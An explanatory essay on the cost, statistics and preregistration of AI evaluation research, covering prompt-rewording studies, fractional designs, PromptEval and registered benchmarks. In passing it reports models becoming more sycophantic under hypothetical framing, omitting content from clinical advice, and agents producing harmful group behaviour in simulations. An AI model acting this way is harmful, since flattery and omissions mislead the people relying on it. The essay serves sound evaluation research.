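A joint registration like the one sketched above requires both sides to run several prompt wordings on hundreds of questions and then keep to a plan. A small team can afford the responses, but a badly designed study can use thousands of them without settling anything. Keeping to the plan also takes time and sometimes prevents a team from calling a result confirmed.

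In mid-2026, a small team new to evaluation research spent five days testing whether rewording prompts changes the results of alignment evaluations, which test for unwanted behavior such as dishonesty. They used one evaluation of honesty, one of whether a model tries to persuade people, and one of sycophancy that they wrote themselves. They had a language model reword the prompts in 26 ways, from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone and hypothetical framing. They expected rewording to affect capable models less, and deeper changes to matter more than superficial ones. They found no clear trend in their results from 14 models.

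### Twelve thousand responses for about 80 dollars

The three evaluations used seven base prompts: two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. Each model answered every base prompt 20 times in its original wording and 4 times in each of 26 rewordings. That makes 20 + 26 × 4 = 124 responses per base prompt, 868 per model and 12,152 in total. The final run cost roughly $80, about two thirds of a cent per response. The team also put in about 100 hours of work, which even at $20 an hour would have cost 25 times as much as the responses.

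The general formula is

cost = specifications × items × repeats × price per response.

In this project, a specification is one model with one wording, and the items are the base prompts. The rewordings account for 10,192 responses (364 × 7 × 4), and the original wordings account for the other 1,960.

The same formula gives a price for the invented joint registration. Four ways of contradicting the model, each with and without instructions to be accurate, make eight specifications. With 400 questions and no repeats, they need 3,200 responses, or about $21 at the project's price. To make sure that the model knows the answers, the experimenter must also find 400 questions that it answers correctly twenty times out of twenty. This takes at least 8,000 more responses and $53, which is more than the test itself costs, but both are affordable.

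### Why the results were unclear

On honesty and persuasion, each model gave only eight responses to each rewording, four for each of two base prompts. The standard error of a rate p measured from n independent responses is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.18 for a rate of one half and eight responses. The original wording had 40 responses and a standard error of 0.08, so the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.19. A rewording would have had to shift the rate by nearly 40 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance.

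Reducing the standard error for each rewording to 0.03 takes about 280 responses. Doing this for all 26 rewordings, 14 models and three evaluations would take about 306,000 responses and cost roughly $2,000.

Repeating the same two base prompts would not achieve this precision for prompts in general, because a rewording may affect different prompts differently. Suppose the average rate under one rewording is one half, and the rate varies between base prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. With B base prompts and R repeats of each, the standard error of the estimated average is √(0.04/B + 0.21/(B × R)).

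| Base prompts | Repeats of each | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 140 | 280 | 0.14 |
| 280 | 1 | 280 | 0.03 |

The team deliberately used few base prompts so that they could run repeats, and later acknowledged that this limited how far their findings generalize.

Many of the original scores were also close to 0 or 1, where a rewording can move them in only one direction. The clearest pattern was that hypothetical framing increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. The team admitted that they had picked this result out of many. Testing 26 rewordings on three evaluations gives 78 possible effects, of which about four would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone.

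Some repeats are still necessary to separate the effect of the wording from random variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt sensitivity, does not separate the two in its main analysis and so treats its estimate as an upper limit. But adding more repeats soon stops being useful. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the uncertainty of an average score among items, prompts, judges and repeats, and calculates how much adding more of each would reduce it.

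On 141 items from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 percent. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the standard error by only another 5 percent. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, most of the variance came from the questions, so asking more questions helped most.

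Messing therefore recommends a small pilot that varies everything at once to find where more responses are worth their cost. The prompt project used a single judge for each evaluation, so its data cannot show how much of the noise came from the judge.

### Running fewer combinations

The team also wanted to test rewordings in combination. Ten rewordings, each either used or left out, give 1,024 combinations. Collecting 280 responses for each combination would cost about $1,900 for one model on one evaluation, and about $79,000 for all 14 models on three evaluations.

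A fractional design runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that each option is on in half of the runs. This invented example uses four of the eight combinations of three rewordings.

| Hypothetical framing | Typos | Polite tone | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Off | 40% |
| Off | On | Off | 20% |
| Off | Off | On | 20% |
| On | On | On | 40% |

Sycophancy averages 40 percent with hypothetical framing and 20 percent without it, while typos and politeness make no difference on average. But the two rows with hypothetical framing are also the only ones of the four in which typos and politeness are both on or both off, so an interaction between typos and politeness could have produced the same numbers.

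With more options, researchers can run a fraction of the combinations that confuses each effect only with more complicated interactions. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) varied five features of how small language models are built and trained, and ran the 16 of 32 combinations in which an odd number of features were on. The effect of one feature is then mixed only with the joint interaction of the other four, and the interaction of two features only with that of the other three. Researchers can also decide which effects they most need to keep apart. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) tested ways of assigning a role to a DeepSeek model, and treated prompt length and persona precision as background factors that should not be confused with the role.

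Most of the reduction in responses comes from varying several things at once. Sixteen combinations with 36 responses each make 576 responses, 288 with each option on and 288 with it off. Comparing the original prompt with five separate rewordings at the same precision would take 6 × 288 = 1,728. But running all 32 combinations with 18 responses each also takes 576 and avoids the confusion between effects. Running only a fraction of the combinations is therefore most useful when each one takes a lot of work to set up, as when it requires training a new model or having a person check that the reworded prompt still makes sense. It is risky if complicated interactions are common, as they may have been in the study of simulated partisans.

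Sometimes a prompt cannot include every component at once, because very long prompts can make a model reason worse. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) study designs in which every prompt contains the same number of components. With seven components and three per prompt, there are 35 possible prompts, but a set of seven is enough to include each component three times and each pair exactly once. This balance is possible only for certain combinations of numbers, so they provide an algorithm that gets as close to it as it can. Since every prompt has three components, the experiment can show which ones help more than others but not whether three are better than none.

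### Estimating many prompts from a few responses

If researchers only want the average over a list of specifications, they can draw a specification at random for each response. With 280 draws, the standard error is at most about 0.03, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million, but they give almost no information about any single specification.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, show how to estimate the accuracy of every prompt template on a list while running each on only a few questions. Their method, PromptEval, borrows a model from educational testing. In its simplest form, each template i has a quality θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and

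probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

A template with a quality of 1 has a 73 percent chance of success on a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 50 percent chance on one with a difficulty of 1. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose pairs of templates and questions at random, keeping the number of runs roughly equal for each template and each question.
2. Fit the qualities and difficulties to the observed answers, which takes seconds on a laptop.
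3. Use the formula to predict the missing answers, then combine predicted and observed answers into a score for each template.

Testing 100 templates on 1,000 questions would normally take 100,000 responses. Maia Polo and colleagues highlight a budget equal to two ordinary evaluations, which here means 2,000 responses, or 20 questions per template. On MMLU, this was enough to estimate accurately how scores were distributed across 100 templates, including the low scores that an unlucky user might get. The simplest version of their method needs no information about which wordings resemble one another, unlike the Gaussian process used for learning rates.

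The method saves money by assuming that a better template is better on every question. If hypothetical framing makes a model more sycophantic about politics and less so about poetry, the simplest version will not detect the difference. The method also needs many items, so it could not have helped a study with two or three base prompts per evaluation.

### A registration that downgraded its own results

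Careful design can reduce the number of responses a study needs, but a strict registration can be burdensome even when responses are inexpensive to collect. *What Does a Harness Repair?*, from the longevity-model project, includes four registered studies. The fourth, registered on November 3, 2026, tested whether an automatic search for better prompts produces ones that make a model neglect the rarer answer when the search uses examples with very unequal numbers of each answer. This study did not use the longevity model.

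The researchers ran 60 searches with two small models on two sets of questions. The computing cost about 291 yuan (roughly 40 US dollars). In all four combinations of model and question set, the model recognized 12 to 18 percentage points fewer of the rarer answers with prompts found on examples split 80 to 20 than with prompts found on evenly split examples. The confidence interval for this difference excluded zero in three of the four combinations.

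Under the registration, any recorded deviation would turn every claim into a description. The researchers also promised in it to compute digital fingerprints of the exact text of every request and commit them before the first call in the replication stage. Instead, the software saved each evaluation's fingerprints just before its calls. The researchers disclosed this beforehand but did not classify it as a deviation. After they had read the results, a review by the AI tool Codex found that it was one under their own rules. They accepted this and repeated the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but 5 of the 12 claims were no longer labeled as having met their criteria.

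The penalty looks out of proportion to the lapse, because the rule treats a late fingerprint the same way as a changed outcome measure. The researchers had committed the list of selected prompts before the replication stage, so they had little room to change the requests later, although readers must trust their private logs to be sure. But the rule does prevent researchers from deciding for themselves which of their deviations are harmless. They reclassified this deviation after seeing the results, but the decision counted against their own claims, which makes it easier to believe.

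A rule this strict could also discourage researchers from recording deviations. And someone who dislikes a result can look for any deviation, however irrelevant, and have every claim downgraded without showing that it affected any of the numbers.

Researchers can avoid some of this by registering exceptions. The same plan allowed one change of graphics card before the replication stage. When the original computer became unavailable, the researchers used this exception without penalty.

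*IatroBench* (2026), a registered benchmark of what language models leave out of clinical advice, is less strict. It lists each registered test beside the test its researchers ran and describes any difference. For the first hypothesis, the registration excluded empty answers, but the analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty answers the score for severe omission. The table reports that five of the six models, all but GPT-5.2, pass under the registered version. Readers can see which claim the change affects and still trust the tests that ran as planned, but they must judge for themselves how much each deviation matters, which the stricter rule was meant to avoid.

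### When a registered model disappears

Even a researcher who follows a plan carefully may have to change it if a provider withdraws a model. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten agents under growing pressure to accept coercion. Some or all of the agents had instructions to refuse harm and protect vulnerable people. With Llama 3.3 70B, these instructions reduced an index of harmful group behavior in English but increased it in Japanese.

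Fukui registered a further study to see whether other models behaved the same way. One was to be Qwen 2.5 72B, but the provider withdrew access to it. Its replacement, Qwen3-235B-A22B, failed a pilot check, so Fukui replaced it with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Fukui recorded these changes in two dated updates to the registration, both made before the main data collection.

A model passed the check if the instructions increased its agents' protective language by more than 20 percent. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and the study's other model, GPT-4o-mini, both passed in the pilot, which had only three runs per condition. In the main study, neither reached the threshold in either language. Protective language rose by 17 percent for Qwen in English, fell by 26 percent for GPT-4o-mini in Japanese, and was nearly unchanged in the other two cases. With so few pilot runs, a model can easily pass by luck, and replacing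 models until one passes makes this more likely.

The harmful effect in Japanese did not recur in either model. A defender of the original finding could cite the failed check as evidence that the instructions had not worked. However, the index still fell in English for both models, significantly for GPT-4o-mini, so the instructions may have had effects that the check missed. Fukui reported all the results and acknowledged that the failed check makes their cause unclear.

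In the registration template by Thomas and colleagues, researchers state beforehand what they will do if a provider retires a model. A ranked list of substitutes would leave them less room for choice than an update written after a model has failed. Retirement can also prevent a critic from trying another prompt wording after publication, so models with public weights are safer for work that others may want to challenge.

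### Waiting and long agent runs

Researchers who commit to testing the next model also have to wait for its release. In the release history that Thomas and colleagues studied, someone who registered on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days and an average of 14.5. The longest gap came over the winter break. These figures cover four developers, and a researcher who accepts models from only one of them would usually wait longer.

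Agent experiments are expensive because many calls produce only one independent observation. Each of Fukui's simulations has ten agents speaking in each of 15 turns, or 150 calls, and the agents influence one another throughout. The 80 simulations in the study of other models took 12,000 calls, almost as many as the whole prompt project, but gave only ten observations per condition. Measuring a yes-or-no outcome with a standard error of 0.03 would take about 280 simulations, or 42,000 calls, per condition. Later calls also cost more because each prompt includes the conversation so far.

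The prompt searches in *What Does a Harness Repair?* were slow for a similar reason. The 60 searches took 53.2 hours in total, which gave five per condition. The researchers knew from their pilot that this was too few for the precision they wanted, and registered their claims about the search as only indicative. Halving the uncertainty from differences between searches would take about four times as many searches, or nearly nine days of computing.
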